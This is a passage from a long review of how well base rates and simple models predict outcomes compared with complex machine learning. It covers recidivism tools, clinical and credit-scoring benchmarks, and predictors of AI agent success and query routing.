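Dressel and Farid concluded that their results cast doubt on the whole effort to predict reoffending. Critics replied that the experiment had been unusually favorable to human judgment. *A Rejoinder to Dressel and Farid* argues that the algorithm was more accurate than individual participants and as accurate as groups of 20.

Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, ran new experiments with 645 participants to see what human performance depended on. They varied three conditions. Only some participants learned after each answer whether they had been right. Some judged the risk of any new arrest, which was common, and others judged rarer outcomes, such as an arrest for a violent crime. In two further data sets, from a midwestern and a southwestern state, some participants saw only age, sex and past arrests,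 while others also read about ten further risk factors, such as employment and drinking.

The Broward County results were as follows. The last column is the accuracy of predicting that nobody will be rearrested.

| Outcome | People, with feedback | People, without feedback | COMPAS | Logistic regression | Always "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any rearrest (base rate 48%) | 64% | 62% | 65% | 68% | 52% |
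| Violent rearrest (base rate 11%) | 83% | 60% | 89% | 89% | 89% |

The first row repeats Dressel and Farid's finding. In the second, people without feedback scored 29 points lower than the tools. They overestimated the risk even though Lin and colleagues had repeatedly told them the base rate. Feedback helped because participants gradually learned to predict rearrest less often. Judges rarely get such feedback and may never hear what became of the people they sentenced.

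Farid told Scientific American that the critics had taken the feedback too literally. Dressel added that people who make these predictions in real courts have experience with the justice system, which the online participants may have lacked. Experience might have the same effect as feedback, but neither experiment tested professionals.

In the second row, COMPAS and the regression were no more accurate than a forecaster who always says no. As with Finley's tornado warnings, any skill they had doesn't show up in their accuracy. An agency deciding whom to supervise most closely needs to tell a 5% risk from a 30% risk, so Lin and colleagues also compared rankings.

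In these records, more information improved the statistical models' predictions but not people's. In the southwestern data, 9% of people on probation went back to prison. The half that participants with the fuller descriptions judged riskiest contained 58% of those who went back, compared with 50% for a random half. The half ranked riskiest by the Level of Service Inventory–Revised, an existing checklist, contained 74%, and the half ranked riskiest by a logistic regression fitted to the same checklist items contained 80%. In the midwestern data, the three figures were 57%, 62% and 66%. When given only age, sex and past arrests, people generally ranked cases about as well as the regression did.

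The reply therefore overturns the claim that untrained people predict as well as statistical tools, which holds only when outcomes are about evenly balanced or people get feedback, and when the description contains a few relevant facts. It leaves intact the finding about simple models. In Broward County, Lin and colleagues' own regression had no more information than the participants and did slightly better than COMPAS. The models that gained most from the fuller descriptions were also simple ones, logistic regressions. They improved because they had more information, as Hand would have predicted, and Lin and colleagues did not test whether a more complex method would have used it better.

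### The 2021 forecasting challenge

*The NIJ Recidivism Forecasting Challenge* (White, Applegarth and colleagues, 2022) describes the results of a much larger test, a competition run by the National Institute of Justice (NIJ), the research agency of the US Department of Justice. The records covered more than 25,000 people whom Georgia released on parole between 2013 and 2015. Contestants received full records for about 18,000 of them. For the other 7,807, they received the background facts but not the outcomes, and had to estimate each person's probability of arrest in the first, second and third years after release. After each of the first two rounds, NIJ removed the people arrested that year and asked for the next year's forecasts. Each round drew 54 to 57 entries.

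NIJ scored forecasts for men and women separately, using the Brier score. It also calculated eight naive forecasts from the training data. The simplest gave everyone the overall arrest rate, and the most detailed was a table with 28 rows, one for each combination of sex, race and age group. First-year arrest rates in this table ranged from 13% for white women aged 48 or over to 43% for Black men aged 18 to 22. The following table compares the overall rate, the best naive forecast and the first-place entry among large teams.

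| Group | One rate for all | Best naive forecast | First-place large team | Skill over best naive forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women, year 1 | 0.196 | 0.190 | 0.172 | 9.6% |
| Women, year 2 | 0.152 | 0.145 | 0.120 | 17.6% |
| Women, year 3 | 0.130 | 0.128 | 0.114 | 11.1% |
| Men, year 1 | 0.215 | 0.210 | 0.190 | 9.5% |
| Men, year 2 | 0.188 | 0.186 | 0.154 | 17.3% |
| Men, year 3 | 0.164 | 0.162 | 0.146 | 9.5% |

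The learned predictors beat the naive forecasts every time. This result is hard to dismiss because NIJ withheld the outcomes and gave the naive forecasts a small advantage by picking the best of the eight after seeing the scores. The margin also did not depend on one exceptional team, since the fourth-place small team in the first year had a skill of 8.5% over the best naive forecast for both men and women.

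White and colleagues mostly report skill against a forecast of 50% for everyone, which makes the gains look larger. For women in the third year, the first-place team had a skill of 54% against that baseline, but forecasting the overall arrest rate for everyone would already have achieved 48%. Some entries did worse than the 50% forecast. The National Institute of Justice reports that the only student entry in the first round scored 0.389 for men, compared with the 0.25 that a constant 50% would have scored.

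The naive tables were also weak baselines. They used sex, race and age but left out prior arrests, which the two-variable Broward models used alongside age. That may be why the best of them improved on the overall rate by only 1% to 5%. The contestants had criminal histories, prison records and neighborhood data, and could add outside sources such as the census, so their advantage over the tables reflects both better methods and more information. A table of age by number of prior arrests would have been a fairer baseline and might have closed part of the gap.

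Leakage may partly explain the large gains in the second year. From that round on, contestants could see how often each person had broken supervision rules or attended programs, but the figures were averages over three years of supervision. A forecast for the second year could therefore draw on events from the second and third years, which a parole officer would not yet know about. The first-year gain, which this problem does not affect, was a little under 10%.

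A separate prize rewarded fairness. NIJ counted every forecast above 50% as a prediction of arrest, calculated the false positive rate for Black and for white parolees, and scored each entry as

(1 − Brier score) × (1 − |difference in false positive rates|)

None of the naive forecasts reached 50% for anyone, so they had no false positives and no penalty. A contestant could also avoid the penalty by keeping forecasts below 50%. If 55% was correct, lowering a forecast from 55% to 49% adds only 0.0036 to the expected squared error. Forecasters get their best expected Brier score by reporting the probabilities they believe, but under this formula they can sometimes score better by changing them. Wheeler (2021) says in *Prelim results for NIJ Recidivism Challenge* that his team deliberately biased its forecasts to meet the fairness condition. The team won the most money in the small-team category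 and also came first overall in the second round, which he attributes partly to luck.

Circo and Wheeler (2025) have since published an open-source version of that entry in *An Open Source Replication of a Winning Recidivism Prediction Model*. A smaller comparison in a student journal, *Bias and fairness evaluation of predictive models of recidivism* (2026), found that boosted trees were more accurate than logistic regression, but that the regression's error rates were more stable across groups of defendants. Age was the most influential variable overall. The evidence is weak, but it fits the older results in that the complex model predicts somewhat better and much of both models' predictive power comes from a variable that any base-rate table could include.

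### What arrest records leave out

All these studies predict arrests, charges or returns to prison, because nobody has a record of who reoffended. Popular Science's *Courts use algorithms to help determine sentencing* notes that the data show only the people who got caught. Suppose 40% of people in each of two neighborhoods reoffend, and the police catch half of the reoffenders in the first and a quarter in the second. The recorded rates would be 20% and 10%, so a table by neighborhood would show twice as much risk in the first. A flexible model with addresses and arrest histories could pick up such patterns in finer detail, and its score would improve because it better predicted where the police make arrests.

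The evidence for the two-variable models comes from one county over two years. Age and prior offenses may well rank people usefully elsewhere, but the reoffending rates are less likely to hold there. The rates also depend on how failure is defined. Among the same 1,000 Broward defendants, 48% had a new arrest of some kind and 11% had one for a violent crime.

People in custody also have little opportunity to commit the crimes that courts want to predict. Lin and colleagues' two-year period excludes any initial detention, but not later time in jail. Banks have the same selection problem with rejected applicants, and here the tool can contribute to it. If 60% of a high-risk group would reoffend when free, and judges keep half of the group locked up for the whole period, the recorded rate is 30%. Some of the tool's correct warnings then look like false alarms, and a new table built from those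 records would put the group's risk at half its true value.

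## Reviews and benchmarks: clinical prediction and credit scoring

The court records came from a few places and contained only a few facts about each person. Medicine and lending offer many more data sets. Researchers in both fields have often tested whether machine learning predicts deaths, complications and loan defaults better than logistic regression does. "Machine learning" here loosely means more flexible methods, such as tree ensembles and neural networks. Logistic regression is itself a learned predictor, so these studies mostly show what complexity adds to a small fitted model. They are only indirect evidence on whether a base rate or a rate table would predict as well.

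### The 2019 review of clinical models

*A systematic review shows no performance benefit of machine learning* (Christodoulou, Ma and colleagues, 2019) reviewed articles from January 2016 to August 2017 that used both logistic regression and machine learning to predict a yes-or-no outcome for patients. The search found 927 articles, of which 71 met the criteria. The review excluded models that used images or signals, where complex methods have an advantage.

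The median study had 1,250 patients and considered 19 predictors. It had only eight events (patients with the rarer outcome, such as death) per predictor. The most common machine-learning methods were single decision trees, random forests (which combine the votes of many trees), neural networks and support vector machines. Of the 26 studies with neural networks, 22 used a single hidden layer, so the review provides little evidence about deep learning.

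The researchers compared AUROCs after a transformation:

logit(AUROC) = ln(AUROC / (1 − AUROC))

AUROC cannot exceed 1, so a gain of 0.03 means more at 0.95 than at 0.75. The logit transformation accounts for this by stretching the scale near 0 and 1. For example, adding 0.34 to the logit raises an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.81 and one of 0.90 to 0.93.

Many studies tried several algorithms or outcomes, which gave 282 comparisons. Christodoulou and colleagues rated each comparison for risk of bias. The last column of the table gives the AUROC that their results imply for machine learning on a problem where logistic regression has 0.75.

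| Comparisons | Number | Machine learning's lead in logit(AUROC), with 95% interval | Equivalent AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk of bias | 145 | 0.00 (−0.18 to 0.18) | 0.75 (0.71 to 0.78) |
| High risk of bias | 137 | 0.34 (0.20 to 0.47) | 0.81 (0.79 to 0.83) |
| All | 282 | 0.25 (0.12 to 0.38) | 0.79 (0.77 to 0.81) |

On average, machine learning had no advantage in the sounder comparisons but a substantial one in the others. The interval in the first row is still compatible with a modest difference in either direction.

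A comparison counted as high-risk if it had any of five flaws, or if the article was too unclear to rule them out:

- The validation was biased, for instance because the researchers had chosen variables or settings using the patients on whom they later tested the model.
- The researchers had used the data to select variables for only one of the two methods.
- They had prepared continuous variables differently, such as by cutting age into bands for one method only.
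- The two methods had different predictors.
- Only one method had a correction for rare outcomes.

The first flaw was the most common, with biased or unclear validation of at least one algorithm in 48 of the 71 studies. Biased validation probably helps flexible methods more, because they have more settings to adjust and can fit the peculiarities of the test patients more closely. When models are given different predictors, a difference in their performance can come from that information rather than from the method.

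The ratings do not prove that these flaws caused the apparent gain, because the two groups of comparisons came largely from different medical problems and some articles may have described sound work badly. But if machine learning had a large general advantage on such data, that advantage should also have appeared in the careful comparisons.

Unusually skilled use does not explain regression's result either. Only seven of the 71 studies checked whether a predictor had a curved relationship with the outcome, and 63 did not mention interactions between predictors. Some researchers argue that machine learning's advantage appears only with a very large number of predictors. In the seven studies with more than 100 predictors, machine learning's AUROC was a median of 0.005 lower than regression's, although all 23 of these comparisons were at high risk of bias.

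Most of the studies measured only how well the models ranked patients. Fifty-six studies did not mention calibration, and only one assessed whether using the model would lead to better decisions. The lack of calibration checks matters because 21 studies used corrections for rare outcomes, which can badly distort the predicted probabilities. For example, if 5% of patients have a complication and researchers discard patients without one until the two groups are equal in size, the odds of a complication in the data increase 19-fold. A model fitted to the remaining patients will then predict a risk of about 50% for someone whose actual risk is 5%. The ranking may hardly change, so the AUROC would not reveal the error.

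### COVID-19 models against single measurements

A study from the first months of the pandemic comes closer to testing a base rate. In *Systematic evaluation and external validation of 22 prognostic models among hospitalised adults*, Gupta, Marks and colleagues (2020) applied published models to 411 patients with COVID-19 at University College Hospital in London. They also tested single measurements, such as age or blood oxygen level on arrival. Of these patients, 28% died and 44% deteriorated, meaning they died or needed more breathing support than ordinary oxygen.

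The models were mostly simple. Thirteen were points scores that staff could add up by hand, and the rest were logistic regressions. Seventeen were designed for COVID-19, and the other five were older hospital scores. Their AUROCs ranged from 0.56 to 0.78. Oxygen level alone predicted deterioration with an AUROC of 0.76, and age alone predicted death with the same AUROC.

Two models predicted deterioration with an AUROC of 0.78. NEWS2, a general early-warning score, predicted it within a day, and the other model predicted it within 14 days. The AUROC for oxygen level covered the whole hospital stay. Because prediction generally became harder over longer periods, this comparison may overstate the models' small lead over oxygen level. No model for predicting death had a higher AUROC than age.

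One points score, derived using a machine-learning method called boosted trees, had an AUROC of only 0.58. But the score relied on a blood test that was missing for more than half the patients, and Gupta and colleagues had to estimate the missing values statistically, so the result is weak evidence against boosted trees.

The models' probabilities were worse than their rankings. Every COVID-19 model that gave probabilities was poorly calibrated, and one overestimated the odds of deterioration by a factor of about 70.

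Gupta and colleagues also calculated net benefit, which measures how good the decisions based on a predictor would be. It counts the people who rightly get treatment and subtracts a penalty for those who get it needlessly:

Net benefit = sensitivity × p − (1 − specificity) × (1 − p) × w

Here p is the base rate, sensitivity is the share of people with the outcome whom the predictor flags, and specificity is the share of people without the outcome whom it does not flag. The weight w is t/(1 − t), where t is the lowest risk at which a doctor would treat. A doctor with a 20% threshold accepts up to four needless treatments for every necessary one, so w is 0.25.

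Suppose that 28% of patients will die without treatment and that a test flags 80% of them, along with 40% of the others. If a doctor would treat at a 20% risk of death, the test's net benefit is 0.8 × 0.28 − 0.4 × 0.72 × 0.25 = 0.152. This is equivalent to correctly treating about 15 of every 100 patients and treating nobody needlessly. Treating everyone has a net benefit of 0.10, and treating nobody always has a net benefit of zero. If the treatment is safe enough to give at a 5% risk, the test's net benefit is 0.209 and that of treating everyone is 0.242, so using the test does more harm than good compared with treating everyone.

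Treating everyone and treating nobody are also the only decisions that a single base rate can support. Forecasting the base rate for every person leads to treating everyone if the rate is above the threshold and nobody if it is below. Net benefit therefore includes a comparison with the base rate.

In the London data, every model did better at the higher thresholds than treating everyone. None had a consistently higher net benefit than the best single measurement across thresholds from 0 to 50%, even though Gupta and colleagues had first removed much of the models' calibration error by recalibrating them all to the London patients. They picked the best single measurements from a list of five drawn up in advance, which left little room for one to be chosen by luck. The main weakness is the small sample from one hospital. The 95% interval for each of the two best models ran from about 0.73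 to 0.83, so some models could have been slightly better than age or oxygen level.

A hospital could build a table of death rates by age band or deterioration rates by range of oxygen levels. The table couldn't rank patients within the same band, but it would need no fitted weights.

### Later clinical reviews

Reviews since 2019 disagree about machine learning, partly because they use different rules to choose among the algorithms a study reports. If a study reports five equally good algorithms, and their measured AUROCs have independent random errors with a standard deviation of 0.02, the highest will exceed the true value by 0.023 on average. Reviews that always use the best result therefore tend to overestimate how well machine learning performs.

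Gogna, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning for Predicting Delayed Graft Function and Graft Survival*, avoided the problem by averaging the algorithms. They reviewed 217 reports on kidney transplants, most of which tried to predict whether the new kidney would be slow to start working or would later fail. In 28 cases, researchers tested machine learning and regression on the same patients. The median difference in AUROC was 0.01 in favor of machine learning, and the middle half of the differences ranged from −0.02 to 0.03.

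The transplant studies had many of the flaws that Christodoulou and colleagues had found. Of the 212 reports that were not restricted to children, 208 were at high risk of bias. The median study of slow-starting kidneys had 201 patients, 44 of whom had a slow-starting kidney. Models tested only on the patients used to develop them had a median AUROC of 0.82, compared with 0.72 for models tested on an independent group. When a report gave both figures for one model, the drop was usually only 0.01 or 0.02, so overfitting may not explain the whole gap. Studies that test their models on outside patients may also differ in other ways.

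In reviews of percutaneous coronary intervention, a procedure that opens blocked heart arteries, the results depend heavily on the comparison. *Machine learning approaches for risk prediction after percutaneous coronary intervention* (Zaka, Mutahar and colleagues, 2024) combined 13 studies with 4.1 million patients. For predicting death, machine learning had a C-statistic (the same as AUROC for a yes-or-no outcome) of 0.89, against 0.86 for traditional methods. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.54). With so many patients, most of the uncertainty presumably came from differences between the studies.

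Yu, Yoo and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing the Performance of Machine Learning Models and Conventional Risk Scores*, reported a much larger gap. They pooled ten studies covering 89,702 people who had the procedure after a heart attack. Machine learning models had an AUROC of 0.88, compared with 0.79 for established scores such as GRACE and TIMI, which doctors calculate from a few facts about the patient.

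But Yu and colleagues counted logistic regression as machine learning. Six of the ten studies used it, and in one of them it was the only new model. In another, it beat a random forest, boosted trees and three other methods. The gap therefore measures the advantage of new models over old scores, whatever their complexity. The new models also had a local advantage, because researchers fitted them to patients from the same hospitals or registries as the test patients. COMPAS lacked this advantage in Broward County. Yu and colleagues also took the best algorithm from each study, and only two of the ten studies tested their models on outside patients. The highest AUROC, 0.99, came from a study of 656 patients at a single hospital.

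*Systematic evaluation of predictive models for futile recanalization before thrombectomy* reviews models that predict which stroke patients will recover poorly even after doctors reopen the blocked artery. The mean AUROC was 0.83 for regression and 0.81 for machine learning, but the averages come from different studies, so the small difference means little. The spread may be more informative, with regression models ranging from 0.78 to 0.87 and machine-learning models from 0.65 to 0.98, which the review attributes to small samples and overfitting.

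Machine learning has its clearest advantage in heart surgery. According to *Artificial Intelligence and the Ethical Foundations of Cardiothoracic Surgery*, Benedetto and colleagues pooled 15 studies and found a C-statistic of 0.88 for the best machine-learning model in each study and 0.81 for logistic regression. This comparison, too, chose the machine-learning models by their results. Three years later, Sinha and colleagues used the records of 227,087 British adults, 6,258 of whom died in hospital. Two tree ensembles reached an AUROC of about 0.834, while EuroSCORE II, an established risk score for heart surgery, reached 0.817 or 0.818. The ensembles also had a higher net benefit, and their calibration deteriorated less over time, though it was not significantly better overall.

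This gain is hard to attribute to chance, given more than 6,000 deaths, but it is small. Among 100 pairs of one patient who died and one who survived, the ensembles would rank one or two more pairs correctly. The gain is about 0.12 on the logit scale, well inside the interval that Christodoulou and colleagues found for low-risk comparisons, so this study does not contradict their review. Some of the gain may also come from fitting new models to British patients rather than from using more flexible methods.

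Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Comparing Machine Learning and Logistic Regression in Clinical Prediction Modelling*, argue that typical clinical data favor regression because the samples are small, the measurements are noisy, and doctors have usually narrowed the predictors down to a few that matter. They cite a study in which random forests needed more than 20 times as many events per predictor as logistic regression for stable performance. Even so, in an earlier review they cite, 73% of clinical regression models had fewer patients than the recommended minimum.

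Two models fitted to different samples from the same population can have similar AUROCs but give the same patient very different risks if the samples contain too few patients. A single AUROC does not show this instability, which matters to anyone using the forecast for an individual. Hu and colleagues conclude that better data would improve clinical predictions more than better algorithms would. Hand similarly argued that new variables usually help more than new methods.

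### Forty-one classifiers for credit

Lenders use scorecards, models that estimate the chance that an applicant will default. *Benchmarking state-of-the-art classification algorithms for credit scoring* (Lessmann, Baesens and colleagues, 2015) compared 41 methods of building scorecards, using eight data sets of consumer loans. The data sets held between 690 and 150,000 loans, with default rates from 4% to 67%. Unlike the clinical reviewers, who relied on other people's experiments, Lessmann and colleagues ran every method themselves on the same data. They repeatedly split each data set in half at random, fitted the models to one half and tested them on the other. They chose each method's settings through further tests within the training half.

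They then ranked the methods from 1 to 41 on six measures, including AUROC and the Brier score, and averaged the ranks across data sets.

| Method | Average rank, AUROC | Average rank, Brier score | Average rank, all six measures | Overall place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best selected ensemble | 7.7 | 5.8 | 8.8 | 1 |
| Plain average of all models | 8.7 | 6.6 | 9.4 | 4 |
| Random forest | 14.7 | 12.6 | 14.8 | 12 |
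| Neural network | 16.2 | 27.5 | 18.8 | 14 |
| Logistic regression | 20.1 | 13.3 | 19.3 | 16 |
| Single decision tree (CART) | 36.5 | 35.9 | 33.6 | 38 |

Ensembles that combine different kinds of model took the first eleven places. The winner combined models selected from a large library of fitted models to maximize accuracy, but an unweighted average of every model did nearly as well, an example of how hard it is to improve on equal weights. The two most elaborate methods, which select a different set of models for each applicant, came 32nd and last.

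Logistic regression did much better on the Brier score than on AUROC. Its Brier score was close to the random forest's and far better than that of the neural network, which ranked applicants well but gave poor probabilities. Someone who needs accurate default rates would draw a different conclusion from this benchmark than someone who only needs to rank applicants.

Ranks do not show how large the differences between models are, so Lessmann and colleagues also estimated the cost of each model's errors. They assumed that accepting a bad loan costs between 2 and 50 times as much as rejecting a good one. Averaged over these ratios, errors cost 3.4% less with the neural network than with logistic regression, 5.7% less with the random forest and 4.8% less with the winning ensemble. The random forest saved more than the ensemble, which was the most accurate model, once accepting a bad loan cost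 at least 11 times as much as rejecting a good one.

These percentages are only a rough guide to a lender's savings. The cost formula adds the error rates for good and bad borrowers without accounting for how many there are of each. If 5% of applicants would default, wrongly rejecting 1% of the good applicants affects 19 times as many people as wrongly accepting 1% of the bad ones.

Lessmann and colleagues report that logistic regression was significantly worse than the best methods, with p-values below 0.001, but eight data sets cannot support that much certainty. Their test statistic for AUROC is 2,775, although the maximum possible with 41 methods and eight data sets is 320. The reported figure fits a calculation that treats each of their 116 training and test splits as a separate observation, even though the splits reuse the same loans. If we count data sets instead, their formula gives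 a p-value of about 0.04 for the AUROC difference between logistic regression and the overall winner, before correcting for 40 such comparisons. The ensembles are probably still better than logistic regression.

Random splitting also removes any drift, because the training and test loans come from the same period. In Hand's British loan data, a tree model's early lead over a linear model faded within a few years. Lessmann and colleagues accept that laboratory comparisons may overestimate how much advanced methods gain in practice.

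### Deep learning and newer kinds of data

In *Deep Learning for Credit Scoring* (2021), Gunnarsson, vanden Broucke and colleagues asked whether neural networks with several hidden layers would do better. Earlier studies had disagreed, and most had used only one data set. Gunnarsson and colleagues compared ten models on ten sets of loans, most of which Lessmann and colleagues had also used.

XGBoost, a program for building boosted trees, had the best average rank, 2.5 out of 10. A neural network with one hidden layer came next at 3.1, followed by a random forest at 3.2. Logistic regression had 3.9, the same as a network with three hidden layers, and a network with five layers had 5.1. Deep belief networks, which learn one layer at a time before the final fitting, took the last three places. Deep networks also took far more work to tune. The researchers tried 2,016 combinations of settings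 for the ordinary five-layer network and 108 for XGBoost, while logistic regression had no settings to adjust.

XGBoost's lead over logistic regression was not statistically significant on any of the four measures in a test that counted data sets. Because that result does not show that the two perform equally well, Gunnarsson and colleagues also estimated the probability that the difference is large enough to matter. They treated differences below 0.01 in AUROC, which measures ranking, as negligible. By that standard, there was a 58% probability that XGBoost is better, a 40% probability that the two are equivalent and almost no chance that regression is better. XGBoost was less likely to be better on estimated profit, where the probabilities, with a different cut-off, were 27% for XGBoost, 66% for equivalence and 8% for regression.

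Some datasets showed larger gaps than the averages. On HMEQ, a set of 5,960 loans, the tree ensembles and the three-layer network did considerably better than logistic regression. Gunnarsson and colleagues suggest that those data contain interactions or curved relationships that the regression missed. A lender has to try a more flexible model to know whether its own data contain such patterns.

Deep learning has done better in credit scoring. Albanesi and Vamossy (2019), in *Predicting Consumer Default*, report that their deep-learning model consistently outperformed standard credit scores while using the same data. As in the heart studies, the comparison was between a newly fitted model and existing scores, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the method and how much from the new fitting.

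The type of data may matter more than the depth of the network. Hjelkrem, de Lange and Nesset, in *An end-to-end deep learning approach to credit scoring using CNN + XGBoost*, predicted default from applicants' bank transactions over the previous 90 days. Machine learning performed satisfactorily on these data, while traditional regression performed poorly. An application form already contains a few summaries that lenders have found useful, such as income and the size of the loan. With raw transactions, the model has to derive useful summaries itself, so a flexible method has more opportunity to improve on regression.

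Neither Christodoulou and colleagues nor the two credit benchmarks tested neural networks already trained on other tables. In *Beyond IID*, these networks did best on small data sets, so they could change the clinical result more than the credit one, at least for patients from the hospitals that supplied the training data.

### What a better ranking is worth to a lender

Gunnarsson and colleagues' profit measure is closely related to net benefit. Leaving out a fixed cost of acting on the score, the average profit per applicant from using a scorecard, compared with lending to everyone, is

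Profit = b × p × D − c × (1 − p) × G

Here p is the default rate, D is the share of future defaulters the lender rejects, and G is the share of good borrowers it rejects. Rejecting a defaulter saves b, and rejecting a good borrower loses c. Dividing by b gives the doctors' formula, with D as the sensitivity, G as one minus the specificity, and c/b as the weight w. The full measure averages the best achievable profit over a range of plausible values of b and c, because lenders rarely know them exactly.

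Suppose a lender has 100,000 applicants a year, of whom 5% would default. Each default costs $5,000, and each good loan earns $500. A new scorecard rejects as many applicants as the old one but catches 55% of the defaulters instead of 53%. The lender then avoids 100 more defaults and makes 100 more good loans, worth $550,000 a year. A lender with 1,000 applicants would gain $5,500, probably less than the cost of building and maintaining the new model.

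The gain also has to occur near the cut-off. In this example, a loan loses money on average if the chance of default is above 9.1%, so the scorecard needs to put applicants on the right side of that line. Better ranking among people with risks of 40% and 60% doesn't affect lending decisions, because the lender rejects them all. Such improvements still raise AUROC, which is how Hand's hypothetical lender got a better Gini coefficient and more defaults.

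Lessmann and colleagues recommend reporting AUROC together with the Brier score and a partial Gini coefficient, which covers only applicants with a predicted default probability below 40%. Across their 41 methods, the ranking by AUROC correlated at 0.54 with the ranking by Brier score and at 0.79 with the ranking by partial Gini. It correlated more closely with the ranking by accuracy (0.88) when each model flagged the same share of applicants as had defaulted in the training data.

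A large ensemble's advantage over a regression has to persist under the drift that Hand described. Regular refitting can help, but an ensemble takes more work to refit and check, and rules limit which kinds of model some lenders may use. Cutting the cost of errors by a few percent can easily pay for this work at a large lender with stable customers, but it may not at a small lender or one entering a new market.

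### Why the two fields differ

Sample size is the most obvious explanation for why complex models helped a little in credit scoring but not in most clinical studies. The clinical studies had a median of eight events per predictor. The training halves in Lessmann and colleagues' credit benchmark had a median of about 29 cases of the rarer outcome per variable, and the largest set had more than 400. Sinha and colleagues' heart-surgery study fits this explanation, since it had hundreds of thousands of patients and machine learning won by about the same small margin as in credit scoring.

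But the two fields also compared different kinds of models. The credit benchmarks included large ensembles of different models, which few clinical studies tried. A single neural network barely beat logistic regression in the credit data, with an average rank of 18.8 against 19.3. If Lessmann and colleagues had tested only single models, as many of the clinical studies did, they might also have concluded that complexity adds almost nothing. None of these studies varied the sample size while holding the data and methods fixed, so the two explanations are hard to separate.

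None of these comparisons, in either field, included a rate table. EuroSCORE II's AUROC is about 0.32 above the 0.5 of a constant forecast, and the tree ensembles add less than 0.02 to that. The heart-surgery comparison does not show how much of the 0.32 a table with a few rows for age and type of operation would capture. The London COVID-19 data suggest that it could be a good deal, at least when one or two measurements carry most of the information.

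## Benchmark records: predicting which model fails on which task

AI benchmarks let us compare a rate table directly with a learned predictor, which the clinical and credit studies did not do. Researchers run many models on the same tasks and often publish every result. The results form a grid with a row for each model, a column for each task, and a pass or fail in each cell. Averaging a row gives a model's failure rate, and averaging a column gives a task's difficulty across models. We can use this record to predict how likely a model is to fail a task without seeing the run.

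### Item response theory

Row and column averages each leave out half of the problem. A model's failure rate is the same for easy tasks as for hard ones, and a task's failure rate is the same for strong models as for weak ones. Item response theory (IRT), which psychologists use to analyze exams, combines the two. Its simplest version, the Rasch model, gives each test-taker one ability, θ, and each question one difficulty, β:

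P(failure) = 1 / (1 + e^(θ − β))

When an AI model's ability equals a task's difficulty, the model has a 50% chance of failing. A model with an ability of 1 has a 27% chance of failing a task of difficulty 0 and an 88% chance of failing one of difficulty 3. For a model with an ability of 2, those chances are 12% and 73%.

The Rasch model expresses a task's difficulty as a number on an open-ended scale rather than as a failure rate. If every AI model has attempted every task once, the fitted abilities and difficulties depend only on how many tasks each AI model passed and how many AI models passed each task. The Rasch model therefore uses little more than the failure rate of each AI model, the failure rate of each task, and a rule for combining them.

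Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026) show in *Agent Psychometrics* how much the combination can help. They studied coding agents, each made up of a language model and a scaffold, the software that gives the model its tools and instructions. They predicted how held-out agents would do on tasks that other agents had already attempted. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real issues from Python projects, each task's past success rate alone gave an AUROC of 0.852, while an IRT model that added the language model's ability to the scaffold's reached 0.930. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, where agents work in a computer terminal, the figures were 0.839 and 0.923.

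The IRT model did better largely because it had information about the agent, which the task rates lacked. It also needs less data than a table of every agent-task pair, which would have no entries for a new agent. However, it works only if the agent's language model and scaffold have each appeared in earlier results.

### When ability passes for difficulty

Pooling attempts by strong and weak agents can make a poor estimate of task difficulty look good. Krsteski and Meyer (2026) demonstrated this in *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts*, using 5,230 tasks from 17 agent benchmarks and results from 497 agents. They ranked attempts by the agent's ability minus the task's estimated difficulty. If every task gets the same difficulty estimate, the ranking depends only on ability, and the AUROC is the chance that the agent in a randomly chosen successful attempt has more ability than the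 agent in a randomly chosen failed one.

| Difficulty assigned to each task | AUROC |
|---|---|
| The same for every task | 0.715 |
| The average for its benchmark | 0.806 |
| The value fitted to its own results | 0.937 |

The second row is a rate table with one entry per benchmark, so it does not distinguish between tasks in the same benchmark, yet it achieves about 70% of the fitted difficulties' improvement over chance. The last row's AUROC is also somewhat inflated, because Krsteski and Meyer calculated it on the same attempts they used to fit the difficulties.

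### Routers and local base rates

A router sends each query to one of several models, ideally the one most likely to answer it correctly. If the router relies on IRT with a single ability per model, it will always choose the model with the highest ability, because that model has the lowest predicted chance of failure on every task. Routing can only improve accuracy if models have different strengths, for example if one is better at code and another at mathematics.

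The k-nearest-neighbor method (kNN) looks for such differences using base rates. It converts each query into an embedding, a list of numbers designed so that texts with similar meanings have similar numbers. It then finds the k past queries with the closest embeddings and averages each model's scores on them:

Estimated success of a model = (1/k) Σ (its score on each of the k nearest queries)

If a model correctly answered 70 of the 100 queries nearest to a new query, its estimated chance of success on the new query is 70%. This is a local base rate. Each new query has its own reference class, and the number of nearest queries used, k, sets how wide that class is.

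*Rethinking Predictive LLM Routing* (Li, 2025) compared kNN with trained routers on ten sets of text queries and models. The score, out of 100, measured how well each router balanced quality against cost. Random choice averaged 40.35. With k = 100, kNN averaged 52.68, compared with 51.71 for a standard neural network and 51.82 for a graph neural network, which represents queries and models as a linked network. With k = 10, kNN's average fell to 49.23.

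A linear regression on the embeddings had the highest average, 53.14, and two other trained routers also scored slightly higher than kNN. The results are better evidence for simple methods in general than for kNN in particular. When Li trained the routers on one dataset and tested them on others, kNN's score fell the least, by 2.63 points, while one trained router's fell by 6.67. But linear regression scored almost the same as kNN on the new datasets, 73.70 against 73.91.

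Li's explanation is that similar queries tend to suit the same models. In two datasets, the models' relative performance on two queries agreed less the further apart the queries' embeddings were. Li expects kNN to have more trouble when a query is unusual and has few close neighbors, or when models' performance changes quickly.

In *The Routing Plateau*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test with 21 routers on five benchmarks. The best router averaged 77.01% accuracy, and kNN came second with 76.95%. They also measured concordance, which is how often a router gives the higher score to the correct model when one model answers a query correctly and another does not. It resembles an AUROC calculated within each query.

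The concordance of kNN ranged from 0.665 to 0.887 across the benchmarks, and none of the 11 other routers compared beat it by more than 0.006 on any of them. The comparison is unusually fair because the routers had the same training data and the same kinds of embeddings.

Lu and colleagues found that routers mostly favored models that were strong overall. The routers' choices changed little on hard queries, which only a few models could answer. Two good routers sometimes chose different models from each other on as many as 70% of queries, but their accuracy typically differed by about half a percentage point or less because their wins and losses nearly canceled out.

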